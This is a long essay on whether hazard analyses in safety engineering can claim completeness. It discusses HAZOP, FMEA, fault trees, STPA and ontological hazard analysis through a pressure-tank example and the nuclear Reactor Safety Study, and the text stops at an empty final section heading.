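# Whether any hazard analysis can justifiably claim completeness

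## Hazard analysis and what a claim of completeness says

Hazard analysis is the systematic search for the ways a system could do harm and for what might cause that harm. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical works, nuclear plants and railways, ideally while the system is still being designed, and they repeat it when the design changes. They list what they find, and designers then remove each item, make it rarer or limit the damage it can do. Eventually someone argues from the list that the system is safe enough to run. That argument covers only what is on the list, so it matters what a claim that the list is complete would mean, and whether anyone can justify it.

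### Losses, hazards, causes and scenarios

Industries differ in their vocabulary, so this section first defines its terms. A *loss* is an outcome that people want to prevent, such as death, injury or major damage. A *hazard* is a state or event of the system that can lead to a loss. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses a stricter definition, in which a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. In one of its examples, a nuclear power plant, whether people die may depend on the wind and on how near the next city is. Engineers cannot change the wind, and perhaps not the distance to the city, but they can do something about the release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss.

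A *cause* is whatever brings the hazard about. Beginners often confuse causes with hazards. In Leveson and Thomas's account, brake failure, a hydraulic leak and a distracted operator are causes, while the hazard is an aircraft that comes too close to something on the ground. A *scenario* is a whole sequence of events and conditions that ends in a loss. An example would combine a hydraulic leak, a warning that nobody noticed, a wet taxiway and a truck in the way.

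### The pressure tank

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a small system that helps explain the terms. A pump fills a tank with fluid from a reservoir in 60 seconds. An operator starts the system by briefly pressing a switch, S1, which energises relay K1 (a relay is an electrically operated switch). K1 then holds itself closed and feeds power through a pressure switch on the tank to a second relay, K2, which turns on the pump motor. When the tank reaches its set pressure, the pressure switch opens, K2 loses its current and the pump stops. An outlet valve drains the tank, the pressure switch closes again, and the cycle repeats. In case the pressure switch sticks closed, a timer relay cuts off K1 after 60 seconds of unbroken power, which shuts down the whole system.

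The tank has no relief valve, the usual device that opens to let fluid out when the pressure gets too high. Vesely and colleagues point out that the outlet valve does not serve as one. They consider it a serious design error that the protection monitors the controls instead of the pressure, and they recommend adding a relief valve and removing the timer.

Their analysis concerns a single unwanted event, rupture of the tank after pumping has started, and to keep the example teachable they leave out all faults in the plumbing and wiring. They draw up no list of hazards. A short one might look like this:

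| Hazard | Losses it can lead to | Some causes |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The pressure in the tank is higher than its wall can bear | Death or injury; destruction of the tank and nearby equipment | K2's contacts weld shut; fatigue weakens the wall; the pressure switch and the timer both fail |
| H2. Fluid escapes where there are people or equipment | Injury; damage; pollution, depending on the fluid | A pipe leaks; the outlet valve opens at the wrong time |
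| H3. The tank is under pressure while people believe it is empty | Injury to whoever opens it | Someone starts the pump during maintenance |

The relief valve would make H1 much less likely. It would also add a cause of H2, because the fluid it releases has to go somewhere.

### Four ways of searching

The Mond Division of the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, in 1963. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, describes how a team from several disciplines examines the parts of a design under a study leader, using guide words to find deviations from what the designers intended. For example, fluid is supposed to flow through the pipe into the tank until the pressure reaches its set value. Applying "more" to pressure gives a tank above its set pressure, and the team asks how that could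 happen and what would follow. Applying "reverse" to flow gives fluid running back to the reservoir, which an engineer worried about explosions might never have considered.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from components. The analyst lists the ways each one can fail and traces each failure forward to its effect on the system. If K2's contacts stick open, the pump never starts and the tank stays empty. If they stick closed, the pump cannot stop. The work grows quickly with the number of failure modes, so analysts take shortcuts. Vesely and colleagues show one in an example with two amplifiers. Each amplifier can fail "open" (90% of failures), "short" (5%), or in 28 other ways that make up the remaining 5%. They assume, without studying them, that all 28 are fatal to the system, which is pessimistic and therefore safe. This shortcut depends on already knowing that the 28 failure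 modes exist.

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from the unwanted event back to its causes. The analyst writes the event at the top, asks what could immediately cause it, and then asks the same about each answer. OR gates join causes that are each enough on their own, and AND gates join causes that must occur together. For the rupture of the tank, the tree reduces to five *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of faults that suffice for the event. Two are single faults, in which the tank itself fails or K2 sticks closed. The other three each pair a pressure switch stuck closed with a fault in S1, K1 or the timer. With the failure probabilities that Vesely and colleagues assume for the exercise, K2 accounts for 86% of the chance of rupture. The pressure switch and the timer both protect the tank by cutting the current to K2's coil, which has no effect once K2's contacts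 have welded.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rests on a different idea of how accidents happen. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a control problem, so a loss can happen even when no component has failed, because the parts interact unsafely. The analyst first identifies the losses and hazards, then draws the system as control loops that show who commands what and what information comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, given when it should not be, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons why any of this might occur.

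For the tank, the command is "run the pump". If it lasts too long, the tank bursts, as in the fault tree. If it comes while a fitter has the tank open, it causes an injury that is not in the fault tree. The last step may also reveal a cause that involves no broken part. Suppose someone installs a stronger pump, so that the tank fills in 40 seconds. The timer, the only protection if the pressure switch sticks, still waits 60 seconds, so it would stop the pump too late.

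### Where completeness enters the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) outlines eight steps in building critical systems such as flight controls, and the safety case is the last. Hazard analysis is the third, after engineers describe the system's surroundings and what the system is to do. The engineers then derive safety requirements from the hazards, check that those requirements deal with all the hazards ("requirements validation"), and later check that the finished system meets the requirements ("verification"). The safety case is meant to show that all of this together is enough, and a regulator or operator can use it to decide whether the system may enter service.

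In outline, the argument for the tank would be that the analysis found H1, H2 and H3, that tests and calculations show the design controls each of them, and that the system is therefore safe. The conclusion does not follow without another premise, that no other hazard matters. This premise is the completeness claim. It is limited to hazards that matter because a hazard may be too mild or too improbable to worry about, or an existing protection may happen to stop it. Many safety cases make only the weaker claim that the search was adequate or sufficient.

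The extra premise becomes more important as engineers get better at controlling the hazards they know about. Vesely and colleagues give an example in which the analysis covers events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and omits others with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate their protection, which reduces the probability of the listed events to about 1 in 1,000,000. The probability of the omitted events is still about 1 in 10,000, so they now dominate the risk, and the designers believe the system is a hundred times safer than it is.

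Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft that was caused by a failure of verification. They trace all the accidents to requirements validation, and some further back, to the hazard analysis or the description of the surroundings. Their main example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 with the MCAS flight-control software, where the engineers did not deal with the likelihood and the hazards of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. This is limited evidence that hazard lists are incomplete, because "did not deal with" could mean that the engineers listed the hazard but gave it the wrong rating. Aviation's record does suggest that in a mature industry the problems arise earlier than verification, in deciding what the system has to be safe against.

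Bloomfield and Rushby also note that the list of hazards changes as engineers address them. A system to put out fires in the electronics bay removes one hazard, but its own possible failures introduce others, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis until no new hazards appear.

### Have you thought of everything?

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, asks in *Ontological Analysis* (2005) whether you have thought of everything and, if you say yes, how you know. He calls this pair of questions "the completeness question". The second is harder to answer because a claim of completeness can be true without being justified. An analyst may have listed every hazard through luck or long experience and still have no grounds for saying so.

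Ladkin holds that it is sometimes possible to prove whether a hazard analysis is complete. Mathematics can settle whether a formal design fulfils its written specification, but not whether the specification was adequate. He adds that common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA cannot establish whether an analysis is complete. A University of Idaho textbook chapter, *HAZOP*, however, credits the guide words with giving the study its "structure and completeness". They do give it structure, because the team has to put the same prompts to every part of the design. But the prompts do not supply the answers, and they do not reach a part that is missing from the drawing. The IEC standard is more cautiously worded and refers to stimulating the participants' imagination. Ladkin's position seems stronger than the chapter's. Vesely and colleagues do not claim completeness for their own methods either. They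 call exhaustive analysis of systems of any complexity "a luxury that we cannot afford", and they describe a fault tree as covering only the faults that the analyst finds most credible.

People disagree about completeness partly because they don't specify what the analysis is meant to list. It could be losses, hazards, causes or scenarios, and a claim of completeness can hold for one of these but not another.

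Losses are chosen more than discovered. Leveson and Thomas leave the choice to the stakeholders (users, operators, customers, management and regulators) and advise the analyst to write down any loss that the analysis deliberately excludes. A list of losses is complete if it covers everything the stakeholders care about, so failing to consult one group can make it incomplete. Vesely and colleagues describe the tank's contents only as "fluid", which leaves much undecided. If the fluid is a solvent, pollution belongs on the list of losses. If it is cooling water for a reactor, an empty tank is also dangerous, and the list of hazards above is missing one.

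The difficulty in listing hazards is choosing the level of detail. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards at the top level, worded broadly and refined later where necessary. Broad wording makes omissions less likely, but an entry can be too broad to be useful. "The tank does something harmful" covers every hazard of the tank without identifying any of them, and Leveson and Thomas reject such entries as circular. Anyone who claims that a hazard list is complete must therefore also state how detailed it is.

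The five cut sets list the causes of rupture, and the list is complete if one accepts the simplifications, which exclude wiring faults, plumbing faults and anything smaller than the named components. The cut sets don't cover H3. Even within these limits, people miss causes. Vesely and colleagues report that students who work through the tank as an exercise most often go wrong by jumping straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, and then they miss K2 entirely. The students were beginners, but they had the circuit diagram for a system of only six components and still overlooked the cause that accounts for 86% of the calculated risk.

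Leveson and Thomas call the four ways in which a command can be unsafe "provably complete". Their claim is about categories, so a team can consider all four and still miss a particular case, such as a fitter being inside the tank.

Scenarios are the most numerous. If each of the six components either works or has failed, there are 64 combinations, and 55 of them contain at least one of the five cut sets. The number grows further if scenarios also differ by the order of the faults, how full the tank was or who was standing next to it. Nobody writes out such a list, and a claim to have covered all scenarios normally means that a shorter list of causes or hazards stands in for them.

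Some gaps in these lists also matter more than others. A relief valve opens at high pressure whatever the cause, so a working valve will probably save the tank even if an analyst overlooks K2. The same valve does nothing for someone who opens a tank at normal working pressure, so if H3 is missing from the list, there may be no protection against it.

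## Why completeness cannot be proven

There are at least four arguments that nobody can prove a hazard list complete. They count against different claims, and the simplest is the weakest.

### Unlimited scenarios, finite lists

1. The number of scenarios that could end in a loss has no limit.
2. Any list that people write is finite.
3. Therefore every list leaves out some scenario.

The first premise is true of most real systems. The pressure tank has only 64 combinations of faults, but that figure assumes that each component either works or has failed. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out that a real valve sometimes only leaks, and that fires vary in size and duration. If leaks, temperatures and times can take any value, the number of possible scenarios is infinite.

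The reply is that a list need not name each scenario separately. A single entry such as "the pressure is higher than the tank's wall can bear" covers every filling time and every order of faults that ends in too much pressure, just as "odd" and "even" together cover all the whole numbers. So the argument refutes only the claim to have written out every scenario, which nobody makes.

A category of scenarios is most useful when one protection deals with everything in it. A relief valve sized for the pump will handle any excess pressure the pump can cause, but it might open too slowly for an explosion of vapour inside the tank, which belongs to the same category. An analyst who groups scenarios must still show that every scenario fits into some category. Stan Kaplan and B. John Garrick proposed an extra category for "everything else" in 1981, which guarantees this but gives designers nothing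 specific to protect against.

### Searching an open world

1. "No further hazard exists" is a claim about everything in the system and its surroundings, for as long as the system runs.
2. A search covers only part of that.
3. Therefore no search, however long, entails that no further hazard exists.

Logicians call a claim of this kind a universal negative. Some universal negatives are easy to prove. For example, checking 25, 26 and 27 proves that there is no prime number between 24 and 28. Checking all 64 combinations of faults in the tank likewise proves, given the simplifications, that no combination leading to a rupture has been missed. Both proofs work because we can list every case, but we can't list everything that could affect the tank. Next year the owner may switch to a different fluid, or a contractor may park a fuel truck beside it.

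The argument is sound, but it also applies to every general claim about the world, including those nobody doubts. A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to find a hazard if there was one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the list lacks a serious hazard, and that one more search would find such a hazard nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a hazard is missing falls from 50% to about 9% (0.05 divided by 0.55). A second search that is equally good and fully independent reduces it to about 1%, and further searches would lower it more but never to zero.

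These numbers are optimistic. A second team using the same drawings and guide words will tend to miss what the first team missed, in which case the chance stays close to 9%. It's also unclear how anyone would know that a search finds nine hazards out of ten without knowing how many there were to find.

### Proofs about models

1. A mathematical proof concerns a description of the system.
2. No proof about the description shows that the description fits the system.
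3. Therefore no proof shows that the list is complete for the real system.

After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, risk analysts made a correct calculation from a wrong description of the plant. Seven of the eleven relief valves that kept the reactor's pressure low failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The analysts estimated how likely the last four had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was losing water faster. They assumed that the valves fail at random, after five and a half hours on average, and calculated a probability of 63%. But their model left out the shared reservoir of compressed air that the valves ran on, and the valves had stopped working because frequent use had emptied it. Lewis and colleagues remark that the same formula gives a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of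 going 500 miles on the next.

I see no way to reject either premise, but engineers can test a model even if they can't prove that it fits.

 

Tests are better at exposing errors in what a model contains than omissions from it. If a model gives a tank's filling time as 60 seconds, a stopwatch will show whether that is right, but no measurement of the tank during normal operation will show that the model omits the fitter who sometimes works inside it.

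### Checking a list against another list

1. To check whether a list is complete, one has to compare it with something, such as a checklist, a record of past accidents or a second team's list.
2. That second list may be incomplete too.
3. Therefore the check cannot establish that the first list is complete, and a check of the second list would need a third.

Ladkin (2016) recalls such a case in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used formal analysis to show that an example in one of Leveson's books was not a complete hazard analysis. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson's analysis had also missed. Each check improved the hazard analysis, but neither could show that no further checks were needed.

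The argument has two limits. First, where a rule generates every possibility, as with the 64 combinations, the analyst can check the list against the rule. This stops the regress, but only within the model. Second, operating experience can expose hazards that nobody imagined, through accidents and near misses. This check is slow, however, and people sometimes get hurt.

### Unconceived alternatives

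None of this shows that actual hazard lists are likely to be incomplete. The philosopher Kyle Stanford's argument about scientific theories would show this, if it carries over to hazards. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he describes the "problem of unconceived alternatives". In Votsis's summary, scientists throughout history have failed to think of alternative theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories of the day. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) states the next step of the argument, that today's scientists are very unlikely to have succeeded where their predecessors failed. Stanford is arguing against scientific realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true.

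Applied to hazards, the argument would be that past analysts missed hazards they could have thought of, and today's analysts are not very different, so today's lists probably have gaps too. This argument is only as strong as the track record behind it. It would be stronger for a new technology than for one whose failures engineers have studied for a century.

Chakravartty (2007) replies that Stanford's problem has the same form as the older "pessimistic induction", according to which scientists will probably have to give up their present theories because they had to give up so many past ones. He contends that a successful answer to the older argument would also work against Stanford's. He also thinks that a more selective realism, committed to only part of a theory, is arguably immune.

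The reply seems to help scientists more than hazard analysts. A rival theory threatens the accepted one because they can't both be true, whereas an unlisted hazard doesn't cast doubt on the listed ones, since the tank can still burst even if the analyst forgot about the fitter. An analyst can therefore easily be selective and trust the entries on the list, but that trust doesn't support a claim of completeness, which is about what the list omits. The analyst could instead be selective about the subject, and claim completeness for the ways a relay can fail but not for the ways people might use the tank.

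### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis report

The nuclear industry faced these problems when it tried to calculate the probability of a meltdown. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Tom Wellock, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission's staff directed a three-year project, which Wellock says cost $3 million. Their 1975 report, also titled the *Reactor Safety Study* and known as WASH-1400, combined fault trees with event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch according to what works and what fails next. The calculated probabilities were very low, and the executive summary presented them with more confidence than the data justified.

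Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a review group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included past critics and defenders of the study, as well as people who had not been involved.

A reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, and the study selected a relatively small number of these accident sequences, or scenarios, as significant. Lewis and colleagues agreed that event trees and fault trees are "conceptually impossible" to make complete in a mathematical sense. They considered this a superficial answer to the question of completeness, because nobody claims that an analysis can cover every sequence. In their view, the important questions are how close an analysis comes and whether the analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions.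 They used "significant" to mean a factor of two or more in overall risk.

The reviewers asked whether the study team had stopped calculating too soon. The team had made rough estimates for the improbable sequences it had identified and left out, and reported that together they added little. The reviewers had no reason to doubt this, though they had not verified it. But such a sum can include only sequences that somebody has identified, so it can't answer the harder question of whether the team had enough engineering insight to identify all the significant ones.

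On that question the group was "of mixed minds". Since the study's publication, nobody had shown that a new sequence would double or triple the estimated risk. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, and the study's probability of a core melt was less than 100 times lower than that experience alone could support. If the study had missed major routes to an accident, early signs of them might have begun to appear, and nobody had recognised any, except possibly Browns Ferry. Some members therefore concluded that unidentified sequences might add anything from a small increment to a small multiple of the calculated risk, but would not increase it by a factor of ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

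Frank von Hippel questioned in a dissenting footnote whether, for a system as complex as a nuclear plant, the method could give such high confidence that the *total* probability of many known and unknown sequences was well below the limit set by experience. That limit was not very reassuring, because reactors that melted down once every 100 reactor-years on average would still have a 5% chance of running for 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. Early signs are more common than meltdowns, so they provide more evidence, but only if people recognise them.

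Testing new sequences one at a time can also miss their combined risk, the sum that von Hippel emphasized. A hundred omitted sequences that each add 1% to the risk would together double it, although none is significant alone. The standard is also relative to the current risk, so an omission that is insignificant today may become significant once engineers make the plant safer, as in Vesely and colleagues' example of the duplicated protection.

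The whole group was less satisfied with the study's treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several protections at once. The study considered these only for event trees it had already selected for other reasons, so it could have missed a fire or earthquake that made a discarded sequence likely. The reviewers didn't think anyone could make a convincing case for completeness here. They recommended concentrating on the initiating events, which they considered mostly known and countable, and named eight kinds, including fires, earthquakes, floods, human error and acts of violence. Eight broad categories are easier to review than billions of sequences. But the reviewers introduced the eight with "among these", so they did not claim that even this short list was complete.

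### Fires, floods and earthquakes

The commission accepted the review and disavowed the study's executive summary. Probabilistic risk assessment regained favor after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The accident followed a scenario the study had identified, though for a different reactor and with a different outcome. Later studies examined several areas that had worried the reviewers.

Flooding is the clearest example of an omission. According to the NRC training course *External Events Risk Analysis* (2016), the 1975 study treated the risk from external floods as negligible because plants were designed for the worst probable flood, and it omitted flooding from inside the plant. Internal flooding was conceivable by then, because in June 1972 the accidental closure of a valve at the Quad Cities plant had burst an expansion joint and rapidly flooded a room containing pumps for several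 systems. Analysts recognised internal flooding as a risk issue only around 1980, and the NRC asked every plant to examine it from 1988.

Those examinations found that internal floods typically accounted for less than 10% of core damage frequency. By Lewis's standard, the omission was not significant for most plants. Flooding mattered more in some layouts, for example where a door opened in a direction that let the water through, and 17 plants identified improvements. An estimate of average risk can therefore be nearly right even if the analysis omits a hazard that matters a great deal at one site.

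A hazard analysis can also list a known hazard, such as an earthquake, without identifying what it would do to a particular plant. Garrick's *PRA-based risk management* (2014), a retrospect on the field, describes a plant whose risk assessment showed that a strong earthquake could make two adjoining buildings interact so that the main control building collapsed. If the same earthquake broke the ceramic insulators on the transformers for off-site power, the plant would lose both control and electricity, and the core would eventually be damaged. Nobody had seen these implications until the seismic analysis. A simple structural change to damp the interaction virtually eliminated the problem.

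Garrick directed risk studies of the Zion and Indian Point plants in the early 1980s. They extended the methods of the 1975 reactor study for external events and uncertainty, but did not settle the question of completeness. In its 1990 update of the reactor study, the NRC advised caution about calculated core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, partly because of "events not considered".

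Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, calls incompleteness the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He blames choice more than ignorance, arguing that analysts know how to do more complete studies but that regulations don't require them and too many decision makers are content just to comply. He would include accidents that affect several reactors at once, damaged roads and communications, sabotage, and how a plant recovers after an accident. He is probably right that more money and effort could fix much of the incompleteness in practice. But he can already name everything he wants to add, so his remedy does not address hazards that nobody has thought of.

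### Justified without proof

A claim is proven if the evidence rules out every alternative, and justified if the evidence gives good enough reason to believe it. People accept most claims about the world as justified rather than proven. A doctor can't prove that a drug used for fifty years has no undiscovered side effect, but she may be justified in believing that it has no common and deadly one. Similarly, someone who can't prove that a list of hazards is complete may still have good reason to believe that it omits no major hazard.

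This is why Ladkin objects to the slogan "completeness is impossible". Hazard analysis teams spend much of their time discussing whether their analysis is complete, and he finds it odd to call the question unanswerable when any decent method has at least an informal test for completeness. He advises analysts to state an objective criterion of relative completeness, show that they have found every hazard that falls under it, and then try to characterise the phenomena it leaves out. One way to define and meet such a criterion is to list all the objects in the system with their properties and relations, which is the basis of his own method, ontological hazard analysis.

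Other engineers on the mailing list were sceptical. Drew Rae replied that determining completeness in this internal sense requires a causal model of the system that is complete for the properties of interest and kept accurate. Paul Bennett thought that proof might be difficult, but that engineers only have to make their best efforts with accepted techniques. Ladkin answered that, as far as he knew, neither had ever tried his method. He added that people had dismissed formal methods as impractical for thirty years, while firms had learned to deliver critical software demonstrably free of run-time errors.

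The software example shows that proofs within a model can be practical, which is a good answer to the objection that they are too difficult. It doesn't answer Rae's point about keeping the model accurate, because run-time errors are defined in advance, while what counts as a hazard depends on the world around the system. Ladkin's procedure allows for this, since its last step is to look outside the criterion. He can therefore accept that nobody can prove a list complete for the real world and still reject the slogan, which gives analysts an excuse to skip the part of the work they can finish.

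## Completeness relative to a model, a vocabulary or a list of losses

Analysts can sometimes prove that a list of hazards is complete relative to a frame, although nobody can prove that it contains every hazard of a real system. They first fix the frame, which consists of a model of the system, a vocabulary for describing what happens in it, and a list of the losses that count. A list has *relative completeness* if it includes every hazard that can be described in the vocabulary, can occur in the model and can lead to one of those losses. The five cut sets for the rupture of the pressure tank are complete in this sense, within a frame of six components that either work or have failed.

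Completeness is trivial in a small enough frame. If the frame contains one component with one way to fail, a list of one entry is complete. It is harder to find a frame that people can search exhaustively and that still contains the hazards that matter.

### Ontological hazard analysis

Ladkin's method starts from an inventory (an "ontology") of a system's objects, properties and relations. He based it on an approach from software. In the mid-1990s his group helped to verify a protocol for mobile phones. They began with the simplest description of what a channel does, a queue in which messages come out in the order they went in. They then added detail in small steps until they reached the real protocol, and Dirk Henkel proved by hand, over some 100 pages, that each description met the requirements of the previous one. If the proofs are right, the requirements can be incomplete only if the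 first description is, and that description is short enough for people to judge by reading it.

The hazard analysis proceeds in the same way:

1. Describe the system very abstractly, and list every object in the description with its properties and relations.
2. Go through the statements that this vocabulary allows and pick out the hazards. The negation of each hazard is a safety requirement.
3. Add a little detail in the form of new objects, properties and relations, and define the old terms by means of the new ones.
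4. Prove that the earlier requirements still hold, adding new requirements where the proof needs them, and search the larger vocabulary for new hazards.
5. Repeat until the description is detailed enough to build from, or to analyse with an ordinary method such as a fault tree.

*Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components* (Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, 2009) describes industrial examples of this approach. The clearest is Sieker's analysis of train dispatching on lightly used single-track lines in Germany. These lines commonly have no signals, and a dispatcher tells drivers by message when they may enter the next section of track, or block. Sieker's first vocabulary had two kinds of object, trains and blocks, and three relations. A train can be in a block, have permission to occupy it under the dispatcher's responsibility, or have permission to occupy it under local responsibility,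 which is a special case. According to the paper, this gave 256 statements, of which a couple of dozen were worth considering and six were safety requirements. One requirement is that if a train is in a block, no other train may occupy that block under the dispatcher's responsibility.

The paper does not explain the figure of 256, but three yes-or-no facts would produce it. They can combine in eight ways, and a statement can allow or forbid each combination, which makes 2⁸ = 256 statements. Three facts about each of two trains would make 2⁶⁴ statements, or about 18 billion billion. Even this small vocabulary gives too many statements to read one by one, so Sieker must have restricted the search in some way.

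At the next level Sieker added stations and tracks, and then clearances. Clearances brought new hazards, such as the dispatcher clearing two trains for the same block. The first six requirements already rule out the collision this could cause, but nobody could have stated this cause earlier, because the vocabulary had no word for a clearance. After a further level added messages, Phil Thornley wrote the procedures in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proofs about code, and proved that they carry out the message exchange. The requirements therefore hold at every level down to the code. Stuphorn and colleagues say the remaining risk lies in the compiler, the hardware, the communications and the people, including whether people use the system as intended.

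The guarantee that nothing is lost between levels covers only requirements that someone has already stated. A train can also derail on a broken rail, which cannot be described in the first vocabulary. Proofs at lower levels will not supply the missing hazard, so someone has to notice the gap when adding new terms.

Ladkin acknowledges a further gap in the second step, where the analyst is supposed to consider all the hazards that the vocabulary can describe. For most systems, the vocabulary allows too many statements to go through. He fills this gap with HAZOP, which he elsewhere says cannot establish completeness. He defends this by arguing that an explicit vocabulary at least makes clear what the team has applied the guide words to.

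In his own trial of this kind, Stuphorn analysed a communications bus, the shared wiring over which a car's pedals, steering and brakes exchange messages. He started with a vocabulary of 14 elements and, by the paper's count, combined them with 13 guide words. That gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 made sense. He could describe only 32% of the deviations in that vocabulary, so he extended it. The share rose to 84% in the second round and 95% in the third, by which time the vocabulary had 54 elements.

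The 95% is the share of deviations already on the list that Stuphorn could express in his own terms, not the share of hazards found, so a deviation that no guide word suggested does not lower it. Students then turned the results into a fault tree of about 150 nodes, which the authors say they would not necessarily trust. The authors ran these trials on their own method and did not compare it with another team's work. The trials are good evidence that the method is practicable but much weaker evidence that it finds more hazards than rival methods.

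### Partitions and prompts

When a vocabulary is too large to go through statement by statement, analysts need a scheme for generating hazards from it. Some schemes are logical partitions, which divide the possibilities so that every one falls into some category. Others are prompts, which remind people of things they might otherwise forget.

STPA's four ways a command can be unsafe are close to a partition. A command is either given or not. If it is given, it comes at the right time or the wrong time, and if it continues, it lasts too short a time, the right time or too long. Leveson and Thomas therefore have a good basis for calling the four ways provably complete. The categories overlap, since starting the pump while a fitter has the tank open is both a command that should not be given and one given too early, but the overlap only adds some work. A command that specifies an amount, such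 as "open the valve halfway", fits only if "given when it should not be" includes giving the wrong amount.

The four ways do not specify the circumstances in which a command is unsafe. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, wrote that STPA had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. He proposed writing every unsafe command as a combination of a controller, a command, whether the controller gives it, and a context made up of the values of certain variables. A computer can then generate all the combinations. For the pump, suppose the pressure is either below its set value or not, and the tank is either open or closed. That makes four contexts, and eight rows once each is paired with the command being given or withheld. The analyst can't forget a row, but someone had to think of "open or closed"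 as a variable. Without it, the analyst can fill in the whole table, now four rows, even though no row includes the fitter.

HAZOP's guide words "more" and "less", together with "as intended", cover every value a pressure can have. "Other than" covers any substitution, but identifies none in particular. "As well as" and "part of" are prompts, and what they yield depends on who takes part in the analysis. Paul Bennett, one of the sceptics on Ladkin's mailing list, told a school student that his job required imagination more than anything else.

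Unlike partitions, prompts can lead an analyst beyond the terms the analysis started with. In *OHA-Beispiel*, Ladkin (2010) works through a communications bus again and treats the guide words as hints. When he applied "where else" to the content of a message, he thought of a message reaching a device it was not meant for. He could not express this in his vocabulary, so he added a term for the intended receiver. He also reports that a hazard missed at one stage tends to turn up at a later one, but admits to having "no theoretical grounds" for the observation.

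In *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) wanted to turn hazard prompts into a set of categories that covers everything without overlap. They were concerned with robots in places that nobody can fully describe in advance, such as a robot waiter in a café with children, guide dogs and holes in the floor. The only boundary available there is the robot itself, so an earlier version of their method sorted the surroundings by how they appear to its sensors, for example as point-like or line-like objects. They concluded that this scheme had no objective proof of completeness. They then looked for an existing ontology with such categories, but found none with all the properties they needed. They also note that, even with such an ontology, analysts could consider every category without identifying every instance.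 Analysts who considered animals, for example, might still not foresee a guide dog lying across the doorway.

### Twelve cells for the tank

The pressure tank is simple enough that we can examine every cell of an STPA grid. The three commands considered here are running the pump, opening the outlet valve, and the timer's command to shut the system down. As in the earlier list of hazards, H1 is too much pressure for the wall, H2 is escaping fluid, and H3 is pressure in a tank that people believe is empty.

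| Command | Not given | Given when it should not be | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | The tank stays empty; harmless unless something needs the fluid | A fitter is about to open the tank (H3) | The pump starts before a fitter has reconnected a pipe (H2) | The pump runs on after the tank is full (H1) |
| Open the outlet valve | The tank stays under pressure when people think it has drained (H3) | Nobody has connected the pipe beyond the valve (H2) | The valve opens only after a fitter has begun to open the tank (H3) | The valve closes while some pressure remains (H3) |
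| Shut the system down | The pressure switch has stuck and the pump keeps running (H1) | The tank stops filling; harmless unless something needs the fluid | A stronger pump has filled the tank before the 60 seconds are up (H1) | The operator restarts the pump before anyone has repaired the pressure switch (H1) |

One person could examine all twelve cells in an afternoon. The grid is complete relative to these three commands and four ways, because it gains cells only if someone adds a command. Each cell has room for many more examples, so the examples are not complete.

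The cause that contributes most to the calculated risk, K2's contacts welding shut, doesn't fit neatly into the grid. The pressure switch and the timer both send the right command at the right time, but the pump keeps running. An analyst might record this as a pump that runs too long, or leave it for the last step of STPA, which includes asking why a correct command might have no effect. An analyst who stopped at the grid could miss it.

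No cell in the grid covers corrosion. Rust can thin the wall until it bursts at normal pressure, even if every command was correct. The hazard list handles this better than the grid, because H1 refers to more pressure than the wall *can bear*, and a rusty wall can bear less. A change of contents is a worse problem. If the owner switches from water to a toxic solvent, all twelve cells stay the same, but a leak that used to make a puddle can now kill someone. The analyst has to revisit the list of losses, and the grid contains nothing to prompt this.

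Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development that engineers used to discover only in operation. This is plausible for hazards that fall in a cell of the grid. An engineer who asks what happens if the shutdown comes too late may think of the stronger pump for the first time. The claim does not extend to corrosion or the solvent, because no cell covers them.

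### Mistakes inside the frame

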